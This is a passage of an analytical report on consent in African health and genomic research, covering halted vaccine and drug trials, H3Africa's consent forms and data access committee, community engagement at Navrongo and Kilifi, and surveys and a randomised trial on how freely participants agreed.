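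Six days later Nantote said that the ministry had not authorised the trial as publicly described. On 19 October police searched Bandim's offices and seized hepatitis B vaccines, but said the seizure did not by itself show anything wrong with them. EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026) gives this sequence and reports that the lead researcher, Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, has abandoned the trial for lack of government approval. By 5 November officials had not commented on the end of the trial and the inquiries were continuing, according to an Al Jazeera report republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026).

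The parents had little part in the dispute. The journalist Samba Baldé met families who had been queuing with their babies at Bandim's clinic since 6 a.m. and were following the news on radio and TikTok. In a signed note to him, the ministry attributed the cancellation to "organizational and logistical reasons" and advised citizens to ask their local health institutions, which were sending questions back to the ministry. A senior health professional told him that officials treated many studies as paperwork. Katia Barreto, a clinic director in the country, complained that a vaccine other countries give without controversy had become a problem "because it was linked to a study".

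### Whether more engagement would have helped

We can test the explanation by asking which objections would have remained if everyone had understood the trials perfectly. In Hohoe, most of the fear of catching Ebola from the vaccine would have disappeared, along with some of the anger about the payment. In Phnom Penh, the union would still have wanted insurance, because it understood the risk and wanted someone else to bear it. In Guinea-Bissau, the main objection might even have become more common, because mothers who knew exactly what the birth dose prevents would have had more reason to want it for their own children.

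Poor terms explain the tenofovir disputes better than poor communication does. The Thai trial supports this, because the work continued after the organisers changed the terms. The ethnographers' evidence also supports it, because in some places the organisations did reach the researchers but made no progress. "Not enough engagement" can mean too little discussion or too little willingness to change the protocol, and more meetings solve only the first problem.

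National politics is harder to rule out. Hun Sen spoke of human rights, but his health ministry never gave official reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was insurance, the sex workers' protest or the government's image. Guinea-Bissau looks like the clearest case of politics deciding the outcome, because the researchers changed the design and got new ethics approval, and the trial was still refused. Schaltz-Buchholzer had complained in February, in a report on MyJoyOnline, that the discussion had moved from science to politics. But the revised design still put half the babies in a comparison group that critics thought should not exist, so the refusal could equally have been about the terms of the trial.

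Rumours contributed to the dispute in Ghana, and in Cameroon the inquiry found many of the allegations false. But rumours tend to grow where people have a reason for suspicion. Parents in Kano had heard about children who died in an experiment, and the Ghanaian researchers had to keep quiet while others talked. Correcting false claims one by one is worth doing, but a community that has been lied to before will reasonably want some power to check what it is told.

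### When a refusal is a safeguard

Asking for a community's agreement is a formality if its refusal can never count as a success, yet research teams naturally count a stopped trial as a failure. It is better to judge a stopped trial by whether the objectors had found a real fault, whether the researchers could have fixed it, and what people who had no say lost when it closed.

By that test Cameroon's government did well at first. It halted the trial, had independent people check the allegations, rejected the false ones and set conditions for resuming, but it failed to get the trial restarted. The Cambodian closure is harder to defend, because the prime minister spoke only in general terms about human rights and the health ministry gave no official reasons that the researchers could have answered. Nobody asked the 960 women whether the trial's terms were acceptable to them, so the closure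 may have protected them or denied some of them a trial they wanted to join.

The Ghanaian refusal did little harm, since the vaccines could be tested elsewhere, but it rested largely on false fears. The case for stopping a trial was strongest in Guinea-Bissau, because in the WHO's view delaying the vaccine could do irreversible harm. In IBTimes UK's *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'*, Magda Robalo, a former health minister, made the objection a matter of respect, saying that researchers should not do to her country's people what they could not do in richer countries. Yet the decision came from a minister who took office three days after a coup and gave "organizational and logistical reasons" for it. Even if stopping the trial was right, the community may not have made that decision.

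In all four countries where a government stopped a trial, the decision kept people out of research. Nobody proposed that a union, a parliament or a ministry should enrol women or babies without asking them or their parents. Only in the Kano case is the accusation that children entered a trial without their parents' informed agreement, and no local body there was in a position to refuse.

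## How African genomic consortia handled consent

The Havasupai had no control over later uses of their blood. The H3Africa network (Human Heredity and Health in Africa) tried to settle in advance who would decide about such uses. It did not fully succeed because most of its projects wrote their consent documents before it had finished its policies. But it published those policies and reviews of how they worked, so readers can follow donors' data from a first meeting with their chiefs to a deep learning project ten years later, and see who could have refused along the way.

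### How the system fitted together

The US National Institutes of Health and Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, launched H3Africa in 2012 with the African Society of Human Genetics. The programme ran until 2022 and funded 51 projects led by African scientists, on subjects from heart disease to tuberculosis. One motive was that African genomes made up less than 2 percent of the world's genomic data, according to *Responsible governance of genomics data and biospecimens* (2025) by Rebai, Abayomi and colleagues, who sit on H3Africa's access committee. They count 23 released datasets and 23,421 biological samples from 16 studies.

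Projects normally started with community engagement and then asked each person for consent, which was usually broad. DNA samples went to H3Africa's own biorepositories, which most consent forms described as being somewhere in Africa. Under the data sharing policy of H3Africa (2020), the consortium's bioinformatics network held each project's data for nine months and then sent them to the European Genome-phenome Archive, a store for sensitive genetic data. Rebai and colleagues explain that Africa had no suitable archive. H3Africa still controls access, because the archive opens the files only to researchers whom H3Africa's access committee has approved.

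The archive's files contain no names, but they can include the native language and tribal affiliation of a participant and both parents. Researchers can use these fields to compare ethnic groups, so group harm remains possible.

### What worried the ethics committees

Each project needed approval from research ethics committees, and many committees were reluctant to give it, which caused long delays. *Engaging research ethics committees to develop an ethics and governance framework* (Tindana, Yakubu and colleagues, 2019) describes committees that feared exploitation if samples left the continent for storage and reuse. In June 2014 the consortium invited 60 members of 40 committees, from 18 African countries, to a meeting in Cape Town.

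The main argument was about broad consent. Many ethics committee members took it to mean permission for any use, with no further review. H3Africa meant permission for future studies that an ethics committee had approved, with a right to withdraw. Some worries remained after this was cleared up. Committees could not track samples abroad, and they doubted that participants with little schooling would understand what they were allowing. Some members pointed out that people often agree because they trust the researchers, whatever the form explains. Some also wanted donors to be able to refuse future use and still join the original study, and there was support for giving communities a role in governing the biobanks.

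Afterwards, the consortium clarified its consent guidelines and changed its draft sharing policy so that the committees that first approved a collection would hear regularly about later requests. At a second meeting, in Zambia in 2015, members were more favourable to broad consent and had moved on to discussing how to govern it.

This shift is hard to interpret. The consortium picked committees that were reviewing its own projects, invited the same people back, and needed their approval. The members may have had their questions answered, or the organisers may have persuaded a friendly group. Tindana and colleagues accept that many committees took no part and that the debate is not over. One of the concessions also looks weaker in the later rules. Under the access committee's updated guidelines (H3Africa, 2020), the secretariat writes an annual report on approved and rejected requests, which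 the original ethics committees can have "upon request".

Participants at a third meeting, in Senegal in 2016, discussed a draft ethics framework based on *ubuntu*, the idea Buchanan and colleagues used to criticise individual consent. Some objected that *ubuntu* was a South African philosophy with political connotations there, so the drafters replaced it with a reference to communal and solidarity-based worldviews. Attempts to base group consent on "African values" will probably meet the same objection.

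### What the consent forms promised

Munung, Marshall and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining informed consent for genomics research in Africa*, asked 19 H3Africa projects for their consent documents. They received 41 documents from 13 projects, which were collecting samples in 22 countries. Seven projects used broad consent and five used tiered consent, which lets donors choose among options. Some of those donors could choose whether leftover samples were stored in a biobank or destroyed. Others could also limit later research to the disease being studied. The remaining project, which studied parasites, asked for consent to that study alone.

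More than a third of the projects offered something like the choice that some ethics committee members had asked for. H3Africa's guidelines left the decision to each project, but Munung and colleagues report that the funders required broad consent. One project started with tiered consent and switched to broad consent for practical reasons. Munung and colleagues think refusing broad consent could shut Africans out of genomics and its benefits, but they dislike outside funders setting ethical norms for Africa.

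The forms also differed on who would decide on later use. Several projects told donors that the ethics committee behind the original study would review new requests. Others named a special committee or the biobank, one named the funding agency, and one site named the country's health ministry. H3Africa's policy gave the decision to a single access committee. A donor who had been told that her own country's ethics committee would decide therefore got a different decision-maker, unless the access committee noticed the promise and sent the request back. The access committee must check each request against the original consent, so it can catch such promises if someone reads the form closely.

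Eight of the 13 projects did not tell donors how long they would keep the samples, and six did not mention H3Africa. Munung and colleagues counted only what researchers wrote in English and French. They left out the translations into local languages, which they thought could number more than 100. Many donors will therefore have heard something a little different.

### Chiefs, durbars and thumbprints at Navrongo

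AWI-Gen, an H3Africa study of obesity, diabetes and heart disease, recruited at six sites in four countries. *Community engagement and feedback of results in the H3Africa AWI-Gen project* (Agongo, Debpuur and colleagues, 2021) is the best account of its consent process. It describes the researchers' own work at the Navrongo site in northern Ghana, in two mainly rural districts with about 165,000 people. The Navrongo Health Research Centre has run studies there since 1989. Two Ghanaian ethics committees and one in South Africa approved the project.

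The team first visited the area's ten paramount chiefs and their elders. At each meeting, three researchers, all from the districts and known there for over two decades, explained the study in the local language and asked for permission to enter. All ten chiefs agreed. Some leaders also raised a worry about pesticides on vegetables and asked the team to take it up with the right people.

About twenty durbars followed. These are formal public gatherings with drumming and dancing, where residents could question the researchers. Each drew 50 to 100 people, for a total of 1,000 to 2,000. That is roughly 1 percent of the population, so most residents cannot have heard about the study this way.

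The centre keeps a database of everyone in the area, and the team randomly selected people aged 40 to 60 from it. A field supervisor visited each person at home to explain why the team had chosen them, what taking part would involve, and that they could refuse. Those who were willing got a lift to a recruitment centre at the district hospital.

At the hospital, staff explained the study again to groups of arrivals. They showed people the sample tubes, because many worried about how much blood researchers take. Those who wanted to continue then gave individual consent in a private room, by signature or thumbprint, in front of a witness. The consent covered health-related studies, future research on how genes affect responses to medicines, data sharing, and storage in a biobank.

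The team enrolled 2,016 people in the main part of the study, 92 percent of its target of 2,200. Almost everyone who reached the hospital consented. This could mean that the process worked, since anyone with doubts could have stayed at home after the household visit. It could also reflect pressure, because it is awkward to back out after accepting a lift and sitting through a talk with neighbours, knowing that the chief supports the study. The number of refusals at each step would help to tell these apart, but Agongo and colleagues do not report it.

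### What went wrong at Navrongo

Agongo and colleagues report that they struggled to explain genetics in Kassem and Nankani, the main local languages, and that biobanking and data sharing were new ideas even to people used to research. Organising a durbar often took several visits, and funerals or bad weather could postpone it at the last minute.

Some participants mistakenly expected to receive their test results soon and thought the centre would pay for any treatment they needed. Agongo and colleagues suspect that the early meetings raised these hopes, and they warn future teams against "exaggerated assurance". A person who gives blood because he expects free treatment has not given fully informed consent, even after repeated explanations of the study.

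The team also found that durbars at the chiefs' palaces worked less well than meetings elsewhere. Residents probably thought palace meetings were for elders and clan heads, and that ordinary people, especially women, had no place there. The team had carefully followed local tradition, which seems to have kept some people away. They recommend holding meetings in open public places instead.

After giving their samples, participants influenced what the community got in return, but not who else could use the data. Participants at Navrongo and the other sites kept asking for results, and the AWI-Gen teams concluded that they had a duty to respond. In 2018 the Navrongo team held six more durbars to present the overall findings. A clinician then met 1,775 of the 2,016 participants in private to explain their individual results and referred those with abnormal results for care. One man was impressed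 that the researchers had come back after three years.

MalariaGEN, an international network that studies the genetics of malaria, had recruited in the same districts in 2010. It studied children under five, so parents had to decide for them, whereas AWI-Gen's adult participants decided for themselves. The two projects also defined the community differently. *Community engagement strategies for genomic studies in Africa* (Tindana, de Vries and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers who examined consent in the MalariaGEN study identified two communities, the Kassena and the Nankana. AWI-Gen counted everyone who lived in the area, including a Buli-speaking minority. Both projects followed the research centre's usual steps, which end with individual consent and give the chiefs no later role.

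### Whether the consent covered companies

After the accusations against the Sanger Institute, H3Africa's leaders asked three academics, Chadwick, Marshall and Royal, to check what the consortium's consent forms told donors about commercial use. Their 2020 *H3Africa Report on Informed Consent and Commercialisation* reviewed 38 documents from 18 projects. The panel was not entirely independent, since H3Africa commissioned it and Marshall had worked on the earlier study of consent forms.

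| What the project told donors | Projects out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Unnamed researchers may receive samples | 18 |
| Researchers in other countries may receive samples | 13 |
| The research may lead to drugs or other products | 7 |
| Commercialisation, or wording that implies it | 4 |
| Drug companies may receive samples | 3 |
| Researchers will not sell the samples | 6 |
| Donors will not share in profits | 6 |

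Most donors had agreed to share with "researchers" without being told that some of them might work for a company. H3Africa's rules treat company scientists as part of the research community, and its data sharing policy allows commercial use case by case "if the consent allows for this". Consent forms that don't mention companies are hard to interpret. The consent could be read as covering company scientists because they are researchers like any others, or as excluding them because donors who were never told about companies have not agreed to share with them. The stricter reading seems safer, given how much trouble the idea of a commercial gene chip caused at Stellenbosch.

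The promise not to sell samples is also ambiguous. If a company gets data without paying, the promise technically holds. But H3Africa members told the panel that people in some participating communities cannot separate commercialisation from payment. A man who was told "we will not sell your blood" may feel cheated when he learns that a firm has patented a test based on it. H3Africa's policy encourages patents on technology that could lead to health products.

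Chadwick and colleagues recommend that researchers state plainly whether anyone will sell samples or share profits, and that they discuss commercial use at community meetings. They also considered a hypothetical case about data from women with cervical cancer. They would refuse an American company that wanted the data for its direct-to-consumer genetic tests, because African populations would gain little and donors might be exploited. They were more sympathetic to a diagnostic company in Zambia, provided the consent allowed it. In their view, commercial use requires consent and must also benefit the people the data came from.

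### The access committee's record

The access committee has nine voting members. Under the guidelines, four are scientists or specialists in data or biobanking, two are ethicists, and the others are a lawyer, a demographer or epidemiologist, and a patient advocate. H3Africa's steering committee and the funders jointly chose them.

The first request arrived in December 2018. By the end of June 2023 the committee had considered 28, of which 13 came from organisations in the United States, six from Africa, and seven from private companies in various places. It approved three at first review, rejected one outright, and sent almost all the others back to the applicants for more information or changes. Sixteen had final approval by that date. A first reply took 69 days on average, longer than the 30 to 60 days in the guidelines.

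Rebai and colleagues' figures suggest that the committee reviewed requests closely, though it rejected only one in 28. About half the applicants whose requests it sent back had to clear up an ethical issue, and almost 40 percent had to say more about how Africa would benefit. The most common complaint, in about 60 percent of cases, was the lack of a clear African collaborator. The committee raised this with all seven companies and half of the academic applicants. The rules require collaboration only for biological samples, so the committee was asking data applicants for more than it could require. Such collaboration is a modest form of benefit sharing that helps African scientists and perhaps, later, patients.

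Rebai and colleagues also report that most applicants seemed to have overlooked group harm. The committee told them to publish in ways that would not stigmatise particular groups, but it is harder to say whether they did. Users must send annual reports, and the committee can end their access if they break the terms. H3Africa's policy also provides for asking a journal to withdraw a paper, but only when a user has published during the first year, which is reserved for the scientists who collected the data. The policy offers no such remedy to a community insulted by a paper.

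By 2026, H3Africa's *DBAC Approvals*, the committee's public list, listed 36 approvals, all but one for data. Three of the approved studies mention deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in their titles. One of these studies, approved in 2025 for a researcher at the University of Mauritius, uses AWI-Gen genotypes from four countries, including Ghana. That year the committee also approved Variant Bio, a US company, for 12 datasets, one of which contains the genomes of 60 AWI-Gen participants from Ghana and Burkina Faso.

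In 2026 the University of Zurich got the same 60 genomes for a study of how population history shaped languages and other cultural traits. This case is harder because consent at Navrongo covered health-related studies and data sharing, and a history of languages is not health research. The approval may still be sound, because the committee had to check the consent terms, and AWI-Gen had a smaller arm on population structure whose participants may have expected this kind of research. But ancestry research upset many Havasupai, and a community might well want a say in such a study.

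### Who could still say no

Several people and bodies could have stopped the use of a Navrongo resident's data, at different points.

| Stage | Who could refuse | What a refusal would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | The ethics committees in Ghana and South Africa | The study at Navrongo |
| Entry | Each paramount chief, with the elders | Approaches to people in that chiefdom |
| Recruitment | Each person selected | That person's participation |
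| Later use | The access committee | One researcher's request |
| After release | The access committee, if the user breaks the terms | That user's further access |

The second row is partly a guess. All ten chiefs agreed, so nobody learned what a refusal would have meant. Each chief probably had a veto in practice, because the team was unlikely to go from house to house against a chief's wishes.

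No community body appears after recruitment. The committee's guidelines give "a community representative" as one example of a lay member, but the only lay seat belongs to the patient advocate, who comes from a network of genetic counsellors, according to H3Africa's published membership list. The committee can decide without her, because a quorum needs only five members, including people with experience of ethics and genetics, and a majority vote settles disagreements. The member with the closest ties to the Navrongo donors is Cornelius Debpuur, a co-author of the AWI-Gen account, who sits on the committee as a demographer. He presumably knows the districts better than anyone else on the committee, but the people there did not choose him.

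Researchers and ethicists carry out the other checks on later use. The committee may ask the scientist who collected the samples about a request, and it treats no answer within two weeks as consent. If members disagree on an ethical question, they can consult outside experts and then the original ethics committee, but a unanimous committee need not consult anyone. An applicant can contest a refusal with the chair, but the guidelines provide no way for a donor or a chief to contest an approval.

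Donors can withdraw, but this may have little effect once their data have been shared. H3Africa's policy lists 14 terms that data users must accept, including bans on trying to identify participants and on selling the data or passing them on. None of the terms requires users to delete the data of a donor who has withdrawn, and none mentions models trained on the data.

The donors' broad consent gives the access committee its authority over their data, but it does not cover the group's own interests. The chiefs agreed to a study of adult illness, and nobody has asked them since about population history or a company's research. The ethics committee members who wanted communities to help govern the biobanks had recognized this problem in 2014. Tindana and colleagues found the same imbalance in a 2015 review of 38 articles on community engagement in Africa, only four of them about genetics. They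 concluded that the known methods mostly serve the early stages of research, such as recruitment, and that how communities should influence later uses of their samples still needed study.

The gap has practical causes. Many approved projects combine datasets from several countries, and Navrongo alone has ten chiefdoms, so asking everyone about every request would make the system unworkable. A less demanding rule would require going back to communities only for commercial use and for research most likely to offend or harm them, such as studies of ancestry or stigmatised illness. Donors' communities could also fill one or two seats on the committee in rotation. Neither change would require the committee to ask each donor again.

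### What outlived the funding

No single programme seems to have taken over all of H3Africa's work. Its biorepositories, data catalogue and access committee have continued, and the Science for Africa Foundation has supported the committee. In a poster, H3Africa (2025) set out a plan to turn the committee into an African access committee that would also serve newer genomics initiatives, such as PAGRA and AGenDA, and large national genome projects. The new committee might eventually oversee other kinds of data too. In 2026 the existing committee was still approving requests under its old name.

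A continent-wide body could save new projects years of work, because they would not have to set up their own committees and relearn the same lessons. But it would be further from any particular village than H3Africa was. The poster promises expert oversight but does not mention seats for the communities that supply the data.

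## What surveys, interviews and randomised trials found

The Navrongo account does not show how free people felt to refuse. Researchers elsewhere in Africa have asked participants, and sometimes people who did not take part, how they decided. Most participants said they had joined freely. Few mentioned pressure from a chief, and they usually found a husband or the head of the household hardest to overrule. Many did not know that they could leave a study, even though researchers had asked each of them individually for consent.

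### Trials that began with the chief

*Engaging diverse communities participating in clinical trials*, the 2010 paper that rejects the term "community consent" for a leader's permission, also describes how investigators in several malaria vaccine trials went from meeting the chief to approaching individual participants. In Balonghin, a village in Burkina Faso, the investigators first met the chief and his elders alone. They then held smaller village meetings until people seemed to understand and accept the study. The chief gave his permission at a ceremony with food and dancing.

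The first trial there needed 30 men, and 112 eligible men volunteered. The team put 60 long sticks and 52 short ones in a drum, and each man drew one without feeling its length while the village cheered. Those with long sticks went on to screening. The game probably explained random selection better than any translated form, because everyone could see chance at work. It also made volunteering public, so a man who had drawn a long stick could still refuse the vaccine, but it would have been embarrassing. The paper warns that some people may feel obliged to join, in case others see them as opposing the whole community and treat them as outcasts.

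In Gabon, drama groups acted out the trial in the local language. In Tanzania, parents took an information sheet home to discuss before fieldworkers visited. In Mali, women spoke freely at the chief's meeting, which the team had not expected. The research centre there kept at least 95 percent of participants through ten early malaria vaccine trials. Participants may have stayed because they were content, because the free care was good or because they felt that leaving would let the village down. The paper doesn't show which of these reasons applied, because it is the sponsor's and trialists' own description of their procedures and not a survey of participants.

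For a recent trial, *A single dose of azithromycin versus placebo for malaria in infants*, researchers in Mali still sought consent from the village first, then the household head and then the child's caregiver, who had the final say. Ethics committee members from five African countries likewise agreed at a 2012 workshop that people could still decline after their community had approved, as Ramsay, de Vries and colleagues (2014) report in *Ethical issues in genomic research on the African continent*. The workshop shows what committee members expect, but not whether villagers feel able to decline.

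### Community representatives in Kilifi

A chief may not know what worries the people in his area, so some research centres look for other representatives. The Kenya Medical Research Institute (KEMRI) and Wellcome have run a research programme since 1989 in Kilifi, an area of about 240,000 people on the Kenyan coast. *Engaging Communities to Strengthen Research Ethics in Low-Income Settings* (Kamuya, Marsh and colleagues, 2013) describes the programme's network of 140 community representatives, using meeting records, questionnaires that all 140 filled in, and a few interviews and group discussions.

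Chiefs nominated the representatives in three localities, and community organisations nominated them in the other eleven. The nominees then needed endorsement at public meetings, which accepted everyone the organisations had put forward but turned down three of the chiefs' nominees because they did not live in the area or had not been selected openly. A chief's choice can therefore differ from the community's, and a public meeting is an inexpensive way to check whether it does.

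The programme wanted representatives who were typical of their neighbours, but only one resident in eleven belonged to an active community organisation, and the poorest were the least likely to belong. More than half of the representatives had been to secondary school, compared with 8 percent of residents who had any schooling. Nearly half the residents were children under 15, which exaggerates the gap. No representative reported following a traditional religion, although 24 percent of residents did. For the next round, the programme stopped recruiting through organisations and held elections at 43 public meetings, with about 250 people at each. *Who should decide about children’s and adolescents’ participation in health research?*, a later study in Kilifi, reports that there are 220 representatives, who serve for three years and are still better educated than average.

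The representatives generally called themselves a bridge, taking the community's concerns to KEMRI and bringing back information. But many wanted to do more than the programme had asked. They offered to accompany fieldworkers to people's homes, and to visit people who had refused and discuss why research mattered. This worried Kamuya and colleagues, because people may find it harder to refuse a neighbour than a stranger.

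The representatives also had their own interests. They pressed for jobs, medical treatment and larger travel refunds, and the programme doubled the refund, which had been about $2 a meeting. One group's chairman said "we can treat and we can bewitch", meaning representatives could speak well or badly of KEMRI. Some neighbours accused them of selling out for large allowances. Others complained that the representatives never visited, and threatened to vote them out.

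Complaints from the network's members contributed to more open hiring of local staff and to new rules on community engagement for every study. *Involving Research Stakeholders in Developing Policy on Sharing Public Health Research Data* describes how the researchers later drew on the programme's engagement work to consult people about sharing research and health surveillance data. Kamuya and colleagues assessed a network that their own programme ran, so their favourable conclusions need some caution. The representatives could advise on studies but could not stop them. That limit seems right, since it would be hard to justify letting people whom a research programme trains and reimburses consent for their neighbours.

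### Decisions made before anyone asked

*Community sensitization and decision‐making for trial participation* (Dierickx, O'Neill and colleagues, 2017) examined two malaria projects run by the Medical Research Council's unit in The Gambia. The researchers were able to ask people about a trial after the village meeting but before anyone had requested individual consent. They interviewed 238 people in depth and surveyed 124, one from each compound in nine villages. A compound is a group of related households that live together under the authority of the oldest married man.

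Only 39 percent of those surveyed had attended the village meeting about the drug trial, but 93 percent knew that the unit was planning a study and 91 percent wanted to join. Even five of the nine people who had heard nothing about it said they would like to take part. Of the 113 willing people, 67 expected good health care or medicine. In the interviews, nobody described research as the unit's main job.

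Most of these people had therefore made up their minds before the consent conversation, largely because of the unit's reputation. This does not make their consent invalid. An old woman whose granddaughter had recovered with the unit's help had good reason to trust it. But the consent conversation then has to correct a strong expectation of treatment, and may come too late to change many decisions.

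The survey also found that some families sent one person to the meeting. One compound head said he had gone so that he could explain everything to the others, adding that "whatever I accept, they will follow". Dierickx and colleagues surveyed compound heads or the next person in rank, because earlier interviews had shown that these people made the decisions. The survey therefore measures what people with authority intended, and is much weaker evidence of what a younger son or a new wife would have chosen.

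A chief's opposition did not always stop people from taking part. One farmer described a village head who told his relatives that giving blood would weaken them. Young people and some elders persuaded others to join anyway, "with or without the *Alkalo*", the local title for the chief. This is one man's account of a chief he plainly disliked, but if it is right, the chief's permission was a courtesy there, and people could take part without it.

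### When the head of the household refuses

*The Importance of Blood Is Infinite* (O'Neill, Dierickx and colleagues, 2016) describes a Fulani village where heads of compounds had much more influence. The researchers chose the village because so many people there had avoided screening for the same drug trial. Over a year, they made repeated visits of a few days each and recorded 30 interviews.

The village had 411 residents in 12 compounds. The trial team screened 174 of them with a finger prick, and only three people refused for themselves. The heads of five compounds refused for everyone living there, so another 149 residents had no chance to decide. The remaining residents were away or ineligible.

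If those 149 people had refused at the same rate as the people the team asked, only two or three would have said no, and the compound heads would have kept out nearly 150 willing people. The real number of willing people was probably much lower, because whole families believed a rumour that the team took too much blood. People in the other seven compounds may also have agreed so readily because their own heads had agreed. Counting refusals cannot show what people would have done without the head's decision.

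Villagers feared giving blood partly because they thought of it as fuel for hard work, and the team arrived during the harvest. They believed that replacing lost blood required meat, oil or rice, which many could not afford. The team was also looking for people who felt healthy, which made some villagers suspect that it was collecting good blood to sell or give away. Screening took only a drop, but participants had to give blood again at each of ten follow-up visits. The team had explained all this many times, and O'Neill and colleagues conclude that more information may not remove fears that come from poverty.

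Fears about sampling also spread elsewhere. According to *A critical examination of research narratives ‘rumours’ and passive community resistance*, criticism of "pumping" blood circulated through social networks even though the researchers had held community meetings. In *Fear and rumours regarding placental biopsies in a malaria-in-pregnancy trial in Benin*, a woman says her whole village refused to let researchers sample placentas after a child died. Refusal by enough people has the same effect as a formal veto, which none of these villages had.

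Households can also end a participant's involvement after it has begun. One Gambian woman told Dierickx and colleagues that her husband found her study identity card and ordered the whole compound to stop taking part, without giving a reason. *Caregiver and community perceptions and experiences participating in an infant malaria prevention trial*, a study of mothers in western Kenya, reports that most objections to blood draws came from other members of the household, particularly fathers and mothers-in-law, some of whom had not attended the information sessions. One father told the mother to pack and leave because she was "selling his child's blood". Mothers whose husbands supported them had heard the same rumours and stayed in the trial. Inviting fathers and grandmothers to the first meetings would probably help, though it might also give them more opportunity to object.

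### Husbands and elders in Nigeria

Two studies by the bioethicist Patricia Marshall, Adebamowo and colleagues asked more directly who gave permission. *Voluntary participation and informed consent international genetic research* (2006) reported interviews with 655 people of African ancestry who had joined similar genetic studies of high blood pressure in metropolitan Chicago and Igbo-Ora, a rural town in Nigeria. *Voluntary participation and comprehension of informed consent in a genetic epidemiological study* (2014) reported a survey of 215 women in a breast cancer study in Ibadan, a large Nigerian city. About half of the women had the disease.

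| | Chicago | Igbo-Ora | Ibadan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 348 | 307 | 215 |
| Said researchers had told them the purpose | 99% | 72% | 100% |
| Said the purpose was to study inheritance | Under half | Under half | 70% |
| Said they could withdraw | 97% | 67% | 81% |
| Married women who asked their husband's permission | – | Nearly half | 19% |
| People who asked elders' permission | – | None | None |

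These differences do not measure the effect of culture alone, because Ibadan and Igbo-Ora differ in size, the studies were about different diseases, and more than half of the Ibadan women had education beyond high school. Within Ibadan, women with less schooling were more likely to ask their husbands.

"Asking permission" can also mean several things. The researchers interviewed 17 of the Ibadan women at length. Five said they would have joined even if their husbands disapproved, and five said they would not. Others expected to persuade their husbands. One woman said that Nigerian custom required her husband's consent, but that she had already made up her mind and "just wanted to gain his consent". On a survey form, she could have given the same answer as a woman who would have obeyed a refusal.

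The researchers interviewed no elders, although the part of Ibadan where they recruited has an active council of elders. But some of the women they interviewed did talk about elders deciding for them. One contrasted her own free choice with the "compulsion" of a village where people join because the *Baale*, the village head, has told them to. Another said that if the *Baale* forbade a study, a villager who joined would be "like an outcast". The malaria trialists had worried about people becoming outcasts for refusing, so a leader's opinion can evidently pressure people either to join or to refuse. But these women lived in the city and were imagining village life, which villagers might have described differently.

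The biggest weakness of both surveys is that they included only people who had enrolled. Suppose researchers invite 200 married women to join a study, and 60 stay away because their husbands forbid it. A survey of the 140 who joined could find that every one felt free to choose, although 30 percent of the women invited had no choice. Ninety-nine percent of the Ibadan women said they had felt no pressure to participate, which is good evidence about how the researchers treated them but no evidence about women who never came.

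Interviewers can seek a husband's agreement without treating it as his wife's consent. In *Factors associated with the knowledge of obstetric danger signs*, a survey of young married women in northern Nigeria, interviewers sometimes asked the husband first, because approaching the woman without his knowledge could have put her at risk. They then asked for her consent in private and told the household that nobody else could hear her answers. The husband could still prevent her from taking part, but she could refuse even if he had agreed.

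### How well individual consent works

Whether a community should decide because individuals understand too little depends partly on how well individual consent works and whether researchers can improve it. Understanding was patchy in all three of Marshall's groups. Fewer than half of the participants in Chicago said that the study was about inheritance, so the problem is not confined to Africa. In Ibadan, only 57 percent recalled hearing about any risks, though some of the others may have heard and forgotten, since surveys like these test memory as well as understanding.

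Addissie, Abay and colleagues (2016), in *Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment*, tested whether rapid ethical assessment improves the consent process. This is a short round of interviews, discussions and observation, usually lasting about six weeks, to identify local ethical problems before a study starts recruiting. The trial took place in Tigray, northern Ethiopia, among pregnant women whom health centres had invited to join a study of human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer.

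The assessment found that people there knew little about research, disliked signing forms, were uncomfortable with male interviewers, and worried about test results and outsiders who offered incentives. The team then rewrote the consent form in more familiar words, added explanatory stories and accepted spoken consent. A lottery assigned one district to the new process and another to the standard form. Each district had two health centres and 150 invited women. About two weeks after consenting, the women who returned answered 25 questions. The 114 women in the district with the new process averaged 73 percent, and the 85 in the other district averaged 45 percent.

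| What the women answered correctly | After the assessment | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| They could stop taking part at any time | 82% | 20% |
| They would not receive test results | 76% | 15% |
| They would not receive payment or incentives | 96% | 42% |
| The study was research | 45% | 31% |
| They had no obligation to take part | 19% | 8% |
| Only the study team would see their health information | 66% | 81% |

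The gap between the districts is large, but a trial with one district in each group cannot show how much of it came from the assessment. If women in one district already understood such forms better, the lottery had a one-in-two chance of putting that district in the assessment group. More women in the assessment district were farmers, and fewer were housewives or had low incomes. Nurses from the local health centres obtained the consent, so one district may also have had nurses who were better at explaining. Addissie and colleagues suggest that using a single district per group may have reduced the study's statistical power, but the problem is more serious than that, because adding more women from the same two districts would not solve it.

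Part of the improvement is probably real, because two of the largest gaps concerned test results and incentives, which the assessment had identified as local worries. It is harder to say which change helped, since the new process altered the wording, the stories and the signature together. In the standard group, 30 percent of women did not return for the questions, against 14 percent in the new-process group. If the women who understood least dropped out, the true gap was even wider.

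Even after the assessment, only 19 percent knew that they had no obligation to take part, yet every woman in that group said she had agreed voluntarily and with full understanding. The question about obligation may have confused some of them, since most knew that they could stop. Even so, the contrast suggests that studies can mislead if they ask people only whether they were satisfied. In the standard group, 81 percent were satisfied with the process, although the group answered fewer than half the questions correctly and nearly a quarter did not deny that the person asking had pressured them.

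Views of standard consent also depend on who is answering. *Balancing Ethics and Culture*, the review of consent in African research, reports that only a fraction of "participants" in an Ethiopian study were satisfied with the standard process. This may refer to a survey in *A mixed-methods study on perceptions towards use of Rapid Ethical Assessment* (Addissie, Davey and colleagues, 2014). The respondents were 241 researchers and regulators, not patients, and about 40 percent of them thought the consent process and information adequate.

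According to Addissie and colleagues' 2016 paper, adapting the language and the process to the local culture had improved comprehension in earlier studies, while simpler sentences, multimedia presentations and shorter forms had not. A rapid ethical assessment helps researchers make these adaptations. It gives the community a role in consent, because local people help researchers find the right words and notice what frightens others, but each person still decides whether to consent.

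Poor understanding is a better argument for requiring both individual consent and council approval than for letting a council decide in people's place. If four women in five think they must take part, an outside body that can stop a bad study protects those who would not refuse. Poor understanding is a weak argument for relying on the council alone, because its vote does not teach a woman that she can refuse.

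### What better evaluation would need

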